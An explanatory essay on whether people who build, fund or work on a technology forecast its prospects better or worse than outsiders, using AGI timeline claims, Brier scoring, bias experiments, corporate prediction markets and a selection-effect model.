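# Are the people closest to a technology better or worse judges of its promise?

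## What does it mean to be close to a technology, and to judge it well?

Insiders, meaning people who build, fund, sell or specialise in a new technology, tend to expect more of it than other people do. They usually know more about it, and they often stand to gain if others come to share their view. An outsider who hears an engineer's forecast therefore has trouble telling how much of the engineer's confidence comes from evidence and how much from the engineer's position. Whether insiders are more optimistic than other people and whether they are less accurate are separate questions, though public argument often conflates them. Evidence that insiders are more optimistic doesn't establish that they are less accurate.

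A current example is the disagreement over the prospects for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that equals or surpasses people across most mental work. In early 2025 Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view". Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, thought AGI "could come as early as 2026". *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) compares these forecasts with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. Over three-quarters of the respondents, most of them academics, thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI.

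Company leaders have not become more cautious since. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview from April 2026, Brockman said the debate about his company's text models was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reports that Altman told TIME magazine in August that he expected OpenAI to declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026. By October, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, according to Hunt's *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (2026).

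But the two camps were answering slightly different questions. AAAI asked about a method, with no date, while Altman and Amodei gave rough dates and didn't specify a method. A person could consistently expect AGI in 2028 and doubt that bigger versions of today's systems will achieve it. Only Brockman's remark directly contradicts the survey majority. Before asking who judges better, it helps to establish what each person is close to and what they are predicting.

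### Ways of being close

A builder designs or makes the technology and sees results before the public does. An investor owns a piece of it and gains if the price rises. In cryptocurrency (digital money that runs on a shared ledger, with no central bank), the investor is often a token holder, someone who bought the coins. A daily user knows how the technology behaves in ordinary use, including how it fails. A neighbouring expert has the technical knowledge to judge the technology but no career or money staked on it, like a cryptographer who has never owned a coin. An application expert knows the work that the technology's makers hope to change, as a radiologist knows how to read scans. By the definition above, builders and investors are insiders, but users and application experts are not unless they also hold shares.

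One person can be close in one of these ways and distant in another. Altman is about as close to AI as a builder can get. He uses Codex, his own company's AI agent, but hasn't let it change how he works. In an August 2026 podcast interview, which The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* summarised, he admitted that he still pastes text between messaging apps and scrolls through his inbox, much as he has for 20 years.

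An interviewer asked Altman about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, which sells software to online shops. Lütke, who spends his nights building a new version of Shopify from scratch to find out what an AI-native one would look like, had said that 2026 would be the year every business was up for grabs. Altman thought this was true of many software businesses, but not of every business. So Lütke, a heavy user of AI who knows his trade well, expected more upheaval than Altman, whose company makes the models. Two chief executives are too few to show what is true on average, but their disagreement suggests that closeness to a technology is poorly described by a single scale from near to far.

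The academics in the AAAI survey are also hard to place. They specialise in AI, so they are insiders to the field. But AAAI (2025) notes that universities do not currently develop the leading models, because of the scale and cost, so on those models many of the respondents look more like neighbouring experts. They have no duty to shareholders, but their field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and according to AAAI its members "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future". That habit could make a group too cautious, just as a shareholding could make a group too hopeful, so it would be a mistake to treat the academics as a neutral baseline for judging company people. Opinion doesn't divide neatly by employer either. Yann LeCun was the chief AI scientist of Meta, Facebook's owner, when he told AFP in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not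 produce human-level AI.

### What the forecast is about

A capability claim predicts what a technology will be able to do. An adoption claim predicts how widely people will use it and with what effect on society. The same company can be more accurate about one than the other. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a target of an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026. In August 2026 he said that a model called Astra met it, according to Latent Space. OpenAI had also hoped that ChatGPT would reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but The Information found that it was only just getting there in late July 2026, seven months late. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the first target, with a model it had not yet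 released, whereas a user count can publicly show that a company fell short.

Altman explains the delay by saying he misread the economy. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," The Next Web quotes him as saying. He had expected disruption soon after GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, but says people "keep buying from the same company". He compared them to customers of Blockbuster, the video rental chain, who kept driving to the shop after Netflix had begun posting DVDs to their homes.

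The argument that insiders know best is stronger for a technology's capability than for its adoption. Working at an AI company gives a person an early look at the next model but very little insight into how long a hospital takes to replace its software. A hospital administrator may well be the better judge of that.

When a technology will arrive is also a separate question from how much it will matter. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would arrive "sooner than most people in the world think" and that it would "matter much less", the journalist Alex Heath reported for The Verge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, holds nearly the opposite view. He told Barfield that even if AGI emerges much later than Altman and Amodei suppose, it deserves serious thought now because it would be the biggest thing ever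 to happen. Which of the two is more optimistic therefore depends on whether the question is about AGI's timing or the size of its effect.

A further ambiguity is whether a large effect would be a good one. Altman, for example, expects a great deal of AI but is noticeably less sure of the outcome. In December 2026 he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", meaning a point where AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) also quotes him saying that his confidence in AI improving itself without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high", and that the process would need limits.

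### Optimism, accuracy and calibration

Optimism here means expecting more of a technology, by giving success a higher probability, an earlier date or a larger effect. It implies no view on whether the effect is welcome. Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. ForecastWatch, which deals in weather forecasts, gives the example of whether it rains 30% of the time when you say 30%.

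Most public talk about technology can't be put to this test because it contains no probabilities. According to Fortune, Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt in late 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 no models could do things that people cannot. One listener will take that to mean 95% likely and another 80%. The predicted event also has to be definite. Latent Space says it normally avoids AGI timelines because they are "so ill defined and unaccountable", which is a fair complaint, since a company may decide for itself that it has reached AGI.

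Where there is a number and a clear outcome, forecasters commonly use the Brier score. Van Gelder (2015), in *Brier score composition*, describes it as the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual outcomes, with each gap squared. In the notation of the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of predictions, f is the stated probability and o is the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a single forecast of 80%:

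- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. If events of some kind happen with frequency q, a forecaster who always says f will average q(1 − q) + (f − q)², which is smallest when f equals q.

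Suppose insiders and outsiders forecast the same ten milestones. The insiders give each one an 80% chance, and the outsiders give each one 30%.

| | Six of the ten happen | Four of the ten happen |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders (80% each) | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Outsiders (30% each) | 0.33 | 0.25 |

If six milestones happen, the insiders were too optimistic: they said 80% and got 60%. They were also more accurate than the outsiders, who missed by 30 points in the other direction. If only four happen, the ranking flips, although neither group has changed its mind about anything. A gap in optimism, however large, cannot tell us which column we are in. It takes outcomes to do that, and for a young technology most of the outcomes have not arrived. (The person who says 50% to everything beats the insiders in both columns, which is worth remembering before awarding anyone a prize.)

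Calibration does not measure how well a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability that ForecastWatch and others call resolution. If six of the ten milestones happen, someone who gave each a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, but has no idea which six would succeed. Someone who gave 90% to the six that happened and 10% to the other four scores 0.01. The two were about equally optimistic, with average forecasts of 60% and 58%, but the second had better resolution. If insiders really do have better information, resolution is a natural place to look for it.

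### Three explanations for insider optimism

The credulity explanation is that being inside a field makes people believe in it too much. Their colleagues agree with them, they have years of effort to justify, and they may have money at stake. If so, people's expectations should rise after they join a company or buy a token, even without new evidence, and insiders' forecasts should turn out too high. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made a related point to Barfield when he said that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". But needing an investment to pay off is at least as much a reason to oversell a technology as to believe in it too much. An executive who privately puts the chance of success at 40% but tells investors 90% is overselling, and an outsider can't distinguish that from credulity using public statements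 alone.

According to the reverse-causation explanation, the enthusiasm comes first and draws people in. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested as much to Barfield: someone very optimistic about present techniques is "probably more likely to go and work at one of the companies". The resulting gap is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who joined each group and not from what happened to them afterwards. If so, future insiders should already be unusually optimistic before they join, and joining should change their views very little. Their optimism could still be right or wrong, since the people who joined may have been gullible or may have seen early what was coming.

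The third possibility, the knowledge explanation, is that insiders expect more because they have better evidence. Their forecasts should then be better than outsiders', above all in resolution, and the gap should shrink once the evidence becomes public. Better evidence should also sometimes lead insiders to expect less than outsiders do. Something like this happened in January 2025, when a post by the AI writer Gwern Branwen fed rumours that OpenAI had secretly made a decisive breakthrough. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman, who could check, told fans to lower their expectations. He had written that same month that the company knew how to build AGI, so he had hardly turned pessimistic, but his view of what OpenAI had already achieved was more modest than his fans' view.

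Selection, knowledge and credulity can all contribute to the same person's optimism. An engineer might give some milestone a 50% chance when her peers elsewhere say 30%, and take a job at an AI company partly for that reason. There she sees unreleased results that justify raising her estimate to 60%. After two years of talking with colleagues who think as she does, she says 80%. Of the 50 points that now separate her from her old peers, 20 came from selection, 10 from knowledge and 20 from credulity. A survey of her and her peers at that point would show the 50-point gap but not how much each factor contributed.

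## Does being close make people believe too much?

One of the fullest statements of the credulity explanation comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2022), in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton University, and their subject is deep learning, the method behind today's AI, in which a large network of simple units learns from examples instead of following written rules. They grant that any field has selfish reasons to advertise itself. But they don't think this explains enough, because many of the researchers they have in mind "genuinely believe their overconfident predictions". (They were working on a book about AI hype, so they had a small stake of their own.)

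### Why builders might fool themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor say the field's central dogma is that solving a new problem takes only training examples. A researcher who believes this has little reason to ask how problems differ. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish perception, such as transcribing speech, from judgment and from social prediction, such as guessing who will commit a crime or do well in a job. Success at transcribing speech is little evidence of success at predicting crime. In a later correction, they withdrew the suggestion that researchers think the future is predictable and explained that they meant researchers are surprised to learn how inaccurate social prediction is and how rarely it beats simple statistical methods.

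Old disputes with sceptics can also make insiders believe too much. A 1986 paper in Nature contained most of the technical ideas behind deep learning, but computers were too slow and datasets too small to show what it could do, and other methods took over. Deep learning's supporters persevered for decades and then proved the sceptics wrong. When someone now tells them that AI can't predict job performance, they tend to assume that person is another uninformed outsider. This is only partly a bias, because sceptics who keep being wrong do deserve less trust. The mistake, if there is one, is applying the sceptics' record to a different kind of question, since the old obstacles were technical and many of the new ones are social.

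Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the field neglects application experts. Doctors and social workers label the data, but developers don't treat them as partners in the design. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a technologist who forecasts the end of a profession to an inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of writers. They admit that chess, Go, computer vision and language support the argument of Rich Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, that building human expertise into AI systems holds back progress. But they reply that those are narrow tasks with clear right answers, unlike car finance, where one team of data scientists struggled even to define what they wanted to predict. A commenter used the essay's own argument against it, objecting that language looks narrow only to people with no expertise in it.

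The researchers also trust benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, more than they should. The money in machine learning came from advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, so researchers got used to declaring a problem solved once test scores were high. Mistakes do more harm in hospitals and on roads. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, describes a tool that learns to detect disease from one hospital's images and may then fail at another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that being surrounded by constant talk of AGI makes it hard even for doubters to stay realistic.

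These observations come from people who know the field, but the essay contains no scored forecasts and no comparison group. It also can't show that being in the field caused the beliefs, since a student could hold the central dogma before enrolling. The complaints about benchmarks and application experts mostly weaken claims about adoption.

### Commercial interest, and what progress has overtaken

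Two years later, the pair and a colleague returned to the subject in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, 2024). They wrote it after news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Industry leaders who had promised years of gains from bigger models were suddenly praising inference scaling, which means letting a model do more computation while it works on an answer. The essay advised readers to stop deferring to insiders about the future of technology, and especially about its effects on society.

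The essay's main reason is commercial interest. While Ilya Sutskever was at OpenAI, the company needed to raise money, so he had an incentive to talk up scale. By 2024 he was running a start-up with far less capital and saying that the age of scaling was over. Outsiders should discount both statements because he had a motive for each, but at least one of them may have been right. His motives also don't show whether he believed what he said. The essay separately claims that he and other insiders do believe it, and are "readily consuming the hype they sell to the world". This second claim is the actual credulity explanation, and psychologists have tested a very similar one.

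The other argument is that technical people give too much weight to technique. Forecasts of AI rest mostly on extending trends, which takes no deep expertise, while business and social factors do at least as much to decide what happens. Whether companies go on building larger models depends on whether the models pay, which an engineer is not specially placed to know. (The essay also doubts that insiders' private information is worth much, which is a separate matter.)

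Some of the essay's technical doubts now look weak. Narayanan and colleagues found the evidence for inference scaling "laws" unconvincing, and they wondered whether having a model write millions of words of reasoning would help with any real problem. They saw signs of the limits that had ended an earlier wave of excitement about reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of models that reason before they answer. Those models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. The 2022 essay looks worse on AGI. Its authors dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent as out of touch with reality and declined to argue the point, though it would be hard to defend that view now without an argument.

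The 2024 essay also warned against dismissing bigger models, and it expected rapid short-term gains from inference scaling. Its claim that products and adoption lag far behind capability has held up much better. Altman conceded a good part of that claim when he admitted that he had misread the economy. So the critics were most accurate about adoption and least accurate about capability, while one would expect the opposite from the companies.

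### How a sincere person ends up too hopeful

Motivated reasoning means going easier on evidence that favours a conclusion you would like to reach, and it doesn't feel dishonest. Someone who wants a claim to be true tends to ask only whether the evidence allows it, rather than whether the evidence forces it, as they would if they wanted it to be false. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had people bargain over a wage, with a costly strike if they failed to agree. Each side's idea of a fair wage was biased in its own favour, and negotiators remembered more of the facts that helped them. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise traced the bias to selective evaluation of information. A builder can become too hopeful just by reading encouraging results more generously than discouraging ones.

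People become committed to an idea through what they have already said or given up for it. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had people do a dull task, then paid them to tell someone else it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those who got $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than people who received nothing, while those who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual interpretation is that $20 was enough reason to lie, while people who had lied for $1 found it easier to decide that the task was not so bad. If that carries over to careers, a founder who gave up ten years for an idea may be more credulous than a well-paid spokesman. But each comparison involved only 40 people, so the evidence is limited.

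The planning fallacy, a term from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. The researchers also asked observers to predict when other people would finish, and the observers overestimated how long the work would take.

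Kahneman's explanation was that people take the inside view, which means they forecast from the details of their own case. The outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. His example, which he and Dan Lovallo recounted in 1993, was a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Every member privately estimated that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, although he already knew how the other teams had done.

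The inside view can mislead people who have no money or pride at stake, simply because a plan is more vivid than a statistic. This is a narrower problem than believing too much in general. It leads people to underestimate how long their own projects will take, but it doesn't obviously lead an engineer to expect too much of a rival's project or to overestimate how much a finished technology will matter.

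### Experiments that assign the side by lot

An experimenter can rule out a selection effect by assigning roles at random. If people in different roles then disagree more than chance would produce, the role caused the disagreement.

At debating competitions, organisers routinely announce a motion, assign each team to argue for or against it, and give the teams 15 minutes to prepare. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, just before the speeches began and again afterwards. Debaters estimated the probability that certain facts were true, for example that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area (Europe's zone of passport-free travel) had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated the probability that their side of the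 motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, so that confidence in their own skill would not affect their answers. A prize draw rewarded accuracy, measured by squared error much as in the Brier score.

After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides were about 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 on which side would win debates elsewhere. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't close either gap, and as far as the researchers could tell, raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 didn't either. On the second day of the online tournaments, debaters still showed about 80% of the factual gap measured straight after the debates. Their choices about donating to charities connected with the motion hardly changed before the debate, and changed only a little after it.

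These gaps are between two opposing sides, but debates over a new technology are more often between believers and bystanders. The online tournaments allow a rough version of that comparison, because the adjudicators answered the same factual questions as the debaters. The adjudicators averaged 54.6, between the debaters' 51.5 and 60.5, so arguing a side moved people roughly 3 to 6 points from a neutral view. The effect is real even though the cause is trivial, but it is small compared with the gaps between AI company leaders and their critics.

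Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed less than half the factual gap of newer ones (about 4 points against 10), but they were just as biased about which side would win. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also scored higher. A start-up founder may benefit in the same way, which would give investors a reason to favour founders who have persuaded themselves.

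The effect is larger in lawsuits. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of participants the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident, in which the rider was suing the driver for $100,000. Before negotiating, each participant guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming within $5,000 of the answer, which was $30,560. Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only after reading it and guessing. The two sides disagreed much more when they had known their roles from the start. Autor (2006), who describes the experiment in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, suggests this is because it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once you have made it. Similarly, people who join a technology company usually learn most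 of what they know about its technology after joining.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Participants who learned their role early again settled less often, and the way they weighed the legal arguments accounted for this, but the effect was substantially smaller than in 1995. Schwardmann and colleagues put the results on a common scale by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary.

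| Experiment | What participants judged | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995 | Fair settlement | 1.09 |
| | Judge's award | 0.93 |
| Hippel and Hoeppner | Fair settlement | 0.65 |
| | Judge's award | 0.39 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Facts | 0.26 |
| | Which side would win | 0.23 |
| | Charity donations | 0.05 |

The tournament effect, averaged over its three measures, is about a fifth of the average effect in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the laboratory average is higher because journals favour striking results and laboratory researchers pick topics that divide people. The smaller estimates are probably the better starting point for applying this literature to working life.

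*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a way to reduce the bias, using the accident case with 98 MBA students. In the ordinary version, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. When students first listed the weaknesses of their own case, the gap fell to $4,676 and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. In the researchers' earlier work, telling participants about the bias had not reduced it. Participants expected the bias in their opponents but thought themselves immune.

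Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found a similar bias in 391 students at two leading American law schools. The students took part in a mock Supreme Court case on insider trading, as counsel for one side or as a judge. About half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who argued for the defendant and 40% of the judges. A reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference. Spamann points out that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias, so a minority could account for the whole gap.

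These participants had little reason to pretend when they gave their predictions. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* tests directly whether people believe their biased judgments. A major accounting firm supplied the participants for its first experiment. Participants favoured the party they were connected with in private as well as in public, which suggests that they believed what they said. An executive who begins by overselling a technology may therefore come to believe the exaggerated claims.

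### Closeness and error at work

Google gave its own employees a way to bet on the company's future. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price works roughly as a probability. The employees traded on such questions as whether a product would launch on time or how many users Gmail would have by the end of a quarter. They used artificial money, which earned them tickets in a prize draw. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, found that prices leaned towards outcomes that were good for Google. (Bo Cowgill had helped to create the market while he worked there.)

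Traders who worked on the project in question, and their friends, were more likely to bet on the optimistic side. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters, who were central to the company but mostly not to the project, were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. Knowing the company well seems to have improved traders' judgment, even though being on the project team made them more optimistic.

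Even the project teams' trades aren't clear evidence of error, because they were neither systematically profitable nor unprofitable. The market was already too optimistic, so people who were even more optimistic should have lost money. The teams may have broken even because their knowledge of the project made up for their optimism. Some of their bets may also not have reflected what they believed. Google showed the prices on its internal home page, so a team could have traded to impress its managers. But not all traders tried to please them. When Google failed to hire a senior executive for six quarters in a row, traders had bet heavily against a hire each time, and one of the company's leaders said he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing".

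The optimism at Google faded over time. Experienced traders bet against it, and those with good records went on to trade more, while less skilled traders dropped out. So the improvement came partly from learning and partly from a change in who was trading. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the same market, found that new employees tended to be optimistic and that traders were more optimistic on days when Google's shares were rising. The finding about new employees fits poorly with the credulity explanation. If colleagues and years of effort make people believe too much, new employees should have been among the less optimistic, because they had spent the least time at the company.

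Cowgill and Zitzewitz also studied two other firms. At Ford, employees bet on which new car features would appeal to focus groups, and they overestimated the features' appeal. Features that divided the employees never reached the required level of support. At Koch Industries, a small group of chosen employees bet mostly on things like commodity prices and elections, and their forecasts were well calibrated from the start. The markets differed in many ways, but the results fit the pattern of people being too hopeful about their own firm's products and more realistic about things like commodity prices.

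Doctors can be too optimistic about how long their patients will live, even with no product to sell. In 2000 Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont published a BMJ study of 343 doctors who had referred 468 terminally ill patients to hospices in Chicago. The doctors told the researchers how long they expected each patient to live. Half the patients died within 24 days. The study counted a forecast as accurate if it was within a third of the actual survival time. By that standard, the doctors were accurate for 20% of patients, too optimistic for 63% and too pessimistic for 17%. On average they overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3.

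Doctors' forecasts were less accurate the longer they had known the patient and the more recently they had seen her. Yet the most experienced quarter of doctors made the best forecasts. As at Google, people judged better when they had experience of many cases and worse when they were attached to the one they were judging. Patients were not randomly assigned to doctors, and those with long-standing doctors may have had illnesses that are harder to predict. But if closeness only gave doctors more information, those who had known a patient for years should have done better than those who had just met her.

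### From an afternoon to a career

A debater holds her position for about an hour, gains nothing if it turns out to be true, and argues the opposite the following week. An AI researcher may hold hers for 20 years, among colleagues who share it, with most of her savings in her employer's shares. Even so, a shift of a few points after 15 minutes doesn't show that 20 years would produce a large one.

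The experiments don't support that arithmetic. Students in Spamann's first class learned their roles five days before the argument, and those in later classes learned them half an hour or less before, but the bias was about the same size. An earlier study by Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin, which Spamann cites, found a similar bias in law students who had typically spent over 30 hours on a case. Neither comparison is a proper experiment on the effect of time, and 30 hours is much shorter than a career. But the results suggest that the bias forms quickly and then levels off, rather than growing steadily.

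People also get feedback over a career that they don't get in a short laboratory experiment. Google's traders found out every quarter whether they had been right. But Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff doubted that ordinary experience would cure litigants, because someone who loses in court can keep blaming the judge instead of his own forecast. A technologist who predicts the result of next month's training run will soon learn whether he was right. If he predicts that AI will transform the economy, he may not find out for decades, and can meanwhile blame missed dates on slow customers or timid regulators. On this reasoning, credulity should distort long-range forecasts and claims about adoption most, and short-range claims about capability least.

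These experiments deliberately gave the debaters and law students no choice of side. Practising lawyers also predict that their own side will win, but as Spamann notes, they had some choice about which side to work for. Almost everyone who works on AI also had some choice about doing so.

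## Or do believers move closer?

People seldom choose work they expect to fail, so newcomers to a field may be hopeful about it before anyone inside has influenced them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this point to Barfield about the people who join AI companies. Those who doubt current techniques can stay at a university and work on something else.

Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested this without giving data. It would explain why new employees at Google are optimistic. It probably applies outside AI too, since someone who thinks a cryptocurrency is worthless rarely buys it.

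### Selection among AI researchers

Ó hÉigeartaigh was talking about which employer an AI researcher chooses. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* starts earlier, with the decision to study AI at all. AI Impacts, a research project that collects and analyses AI forecasts, assumes that a person's expected date for human-level AI depends partly on what she knows about AI and partly on unrelated things, such as her general optimism and her understanding of the history of technology. People who are hopeful for these unrelated reasons seem more likely to enter the field. Within it, those who think human-level AI is feasible soon seem more likely to work on AGI in particular, so AGI researchers have been selected for optimism twice.

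AI Impacts concludes that experts will predict earlier dates than equally well-informed random people would, and that the experts' dates are therefore probably too early. This argument applies only to the extent that forecasts rely on personal judgment. Temperament has less influence when a forecaster follows an explicit procedure that others can check, but AI Impacts thought most AI forecasts depended heavily on judgment.

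Its evidence is a set of public predictions first gathered by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. For each prediction, AI Impacts worked out the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. The medians below are for predictions made since 2000 and come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | Median year | Statements |
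|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 | 6 |
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 16 |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 6 |

AGI researchers were 18 years more optimistic than other AI researchers, which AI Impacts rounds to two decades. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by only about five years, and the most pessimistic by at least 60. AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on the bias.

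AI Impacts acknowledges several weaknesses in its analysis. AGI researchers may simply know more than their colleagues. Wishful thinking or the planning fallacy could produce the same pattern without any selection. The samples of futurists and outsiders are small, and it isn't always clear who belongs in them. The predictions also span at least 12 years, so some people had seen progress that others hadn't. Everyone in the dataset had chosen to make a public prediction, which is another form of selection. By contrast, a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford found that computer scientists' views were not very different from those of other academics, although AI Impacts had not looked into that result in detail.

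The futurists expected human-level AI about as soon as the AGI researchers did. Their work doesn't give them access to unpublished laboratory results, but people excited about the future might well become futurists. In this small sample of futurists, enthusiasm for the subject seems to be enough to produce early predictions.

The weakest step is inferring error from disagreement. AI Impacts accepts that part of the gap should come from undue pessimism among the people left behind, because their most hopeful members have moved away, but argues that most of the bias should lie with the people who entered, because they are a much smaller group. That follows only if the whole population is right on average. If everyone starts out too pessimistic, the people who enter may be the only ones near the truth. For instance, Hassabis's estimate of two to three years falls well before the AGI researchers'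 median of 2033. He is an insider too, so his estimate can't settle the matter. But if he is roughly right, pushing the AGI researchers' forecasts back by two decades would have made them much less accurate.

### How a careful person overrates her own choice

AI Impacts' argument relies on differences in temperament, but selection can make people too optimistic even without them. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, models people who reason properly but start from different opinions (differing priors, in economists' terms). Each person picks the action she thinks most likely to succeed. She is more likely to have picked an action whose chances she overestimated than one whose chances she underestimated, because overestimating an action helps put it at the top of her list.

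Suppose a student is choosing between three research fields, each with a 50% chance of a breakthrough. Her impression of each field is equally likely to be 30%, 50% or 70%, so she has no bias for or against any of them. If she joins the field that looks best to her, her impression of it will average 63%. With ten fields to choose from, it would average almost 70%, and with only one, 50%. The bias is therefore greatest for people with the most options, which is a problem for technology companies that prefer to hire them.

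Each person in such a model also thinks the others are too hopeful about their own fields. A student who chose robotics may give nuclear fusion a 50% chance of success, while her friend who chose fusion gives it 70%. She thinks he has fallen for the hype, and he thinks the same about her and robotics, though neither has been careless or dishonest.

Van den Steen derives several other familiar biases from the same mechanism. People credit success to their own choice of action, blame failure on outside causes, and overestimate both their control over the result and the precision of their estimates. The model in *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002) shows how such biases hinder learning. If a founder gave her plan a 70% chance of success and it fails, she has more reason to blame bad luck than an onlooker who gave it 40%. So a technologist who blames a missed date on slow customers may be reasoning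 sensibly from an initial opinion that was too high, rather than engaging in motivated reasoning.

Experiments support the basic idea. The four studies in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, found that students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose. If the idea is right, people overrate an option before they choose it, and choose it partly for that reason, whereas motivated reasoning would lead them to talk themselves into a choice they had already made. People can correct for the initial overrating by lowering their estimate of whichever option looks best, but the participants behaved as though they were unaware of the problem.

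### Who is wrong?

A numerical example shows how much selection can explain. Suppose people estimate how many years away a milestone is. Their estimates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 30 years and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them lie between 20 and 40. The true answer is also 30, so people are right on average. Anyone whose estimate is under 20 enters the field, and everyone else stays out.

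The cut-off of 20 is one standard deviation below the mean, and about 16% of people fall below it. A standard formula gives the average estimate on each side:

Entrants: 30 − 10 × (0.24197 / 0.15866) ≈ 14.7 years

Everyone else: 30 + 10 × (0.24197 / 0.84134) ≈ 32.9 years

Here 0.24197 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, and the numbers below it are the shares of people who enter and who stay out. The gap between the groups is 18 years, the same as the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the MIRI data. The match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that selection alone could produce a gap of that size, even if nobody was influenced by colleagues, reasoned badly or had money at stake.

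Suppose each entrant now gets a second estimate that is as reliable as her first but has no bias, so the new estimates average 30 years. If she gives the two equal weight, the entrants' average rises from 14.7 to 22.4 years, which halves its error. The entrants are still about 10 years more optimistic than the people outside, and their average is 7.6 years from the truth, compared with 2.9 for the outsiders. Someone who surveyed both groups at this point could easily conclude that joining the field had made its members credulous, when it had made them less optimistic and more accurate.

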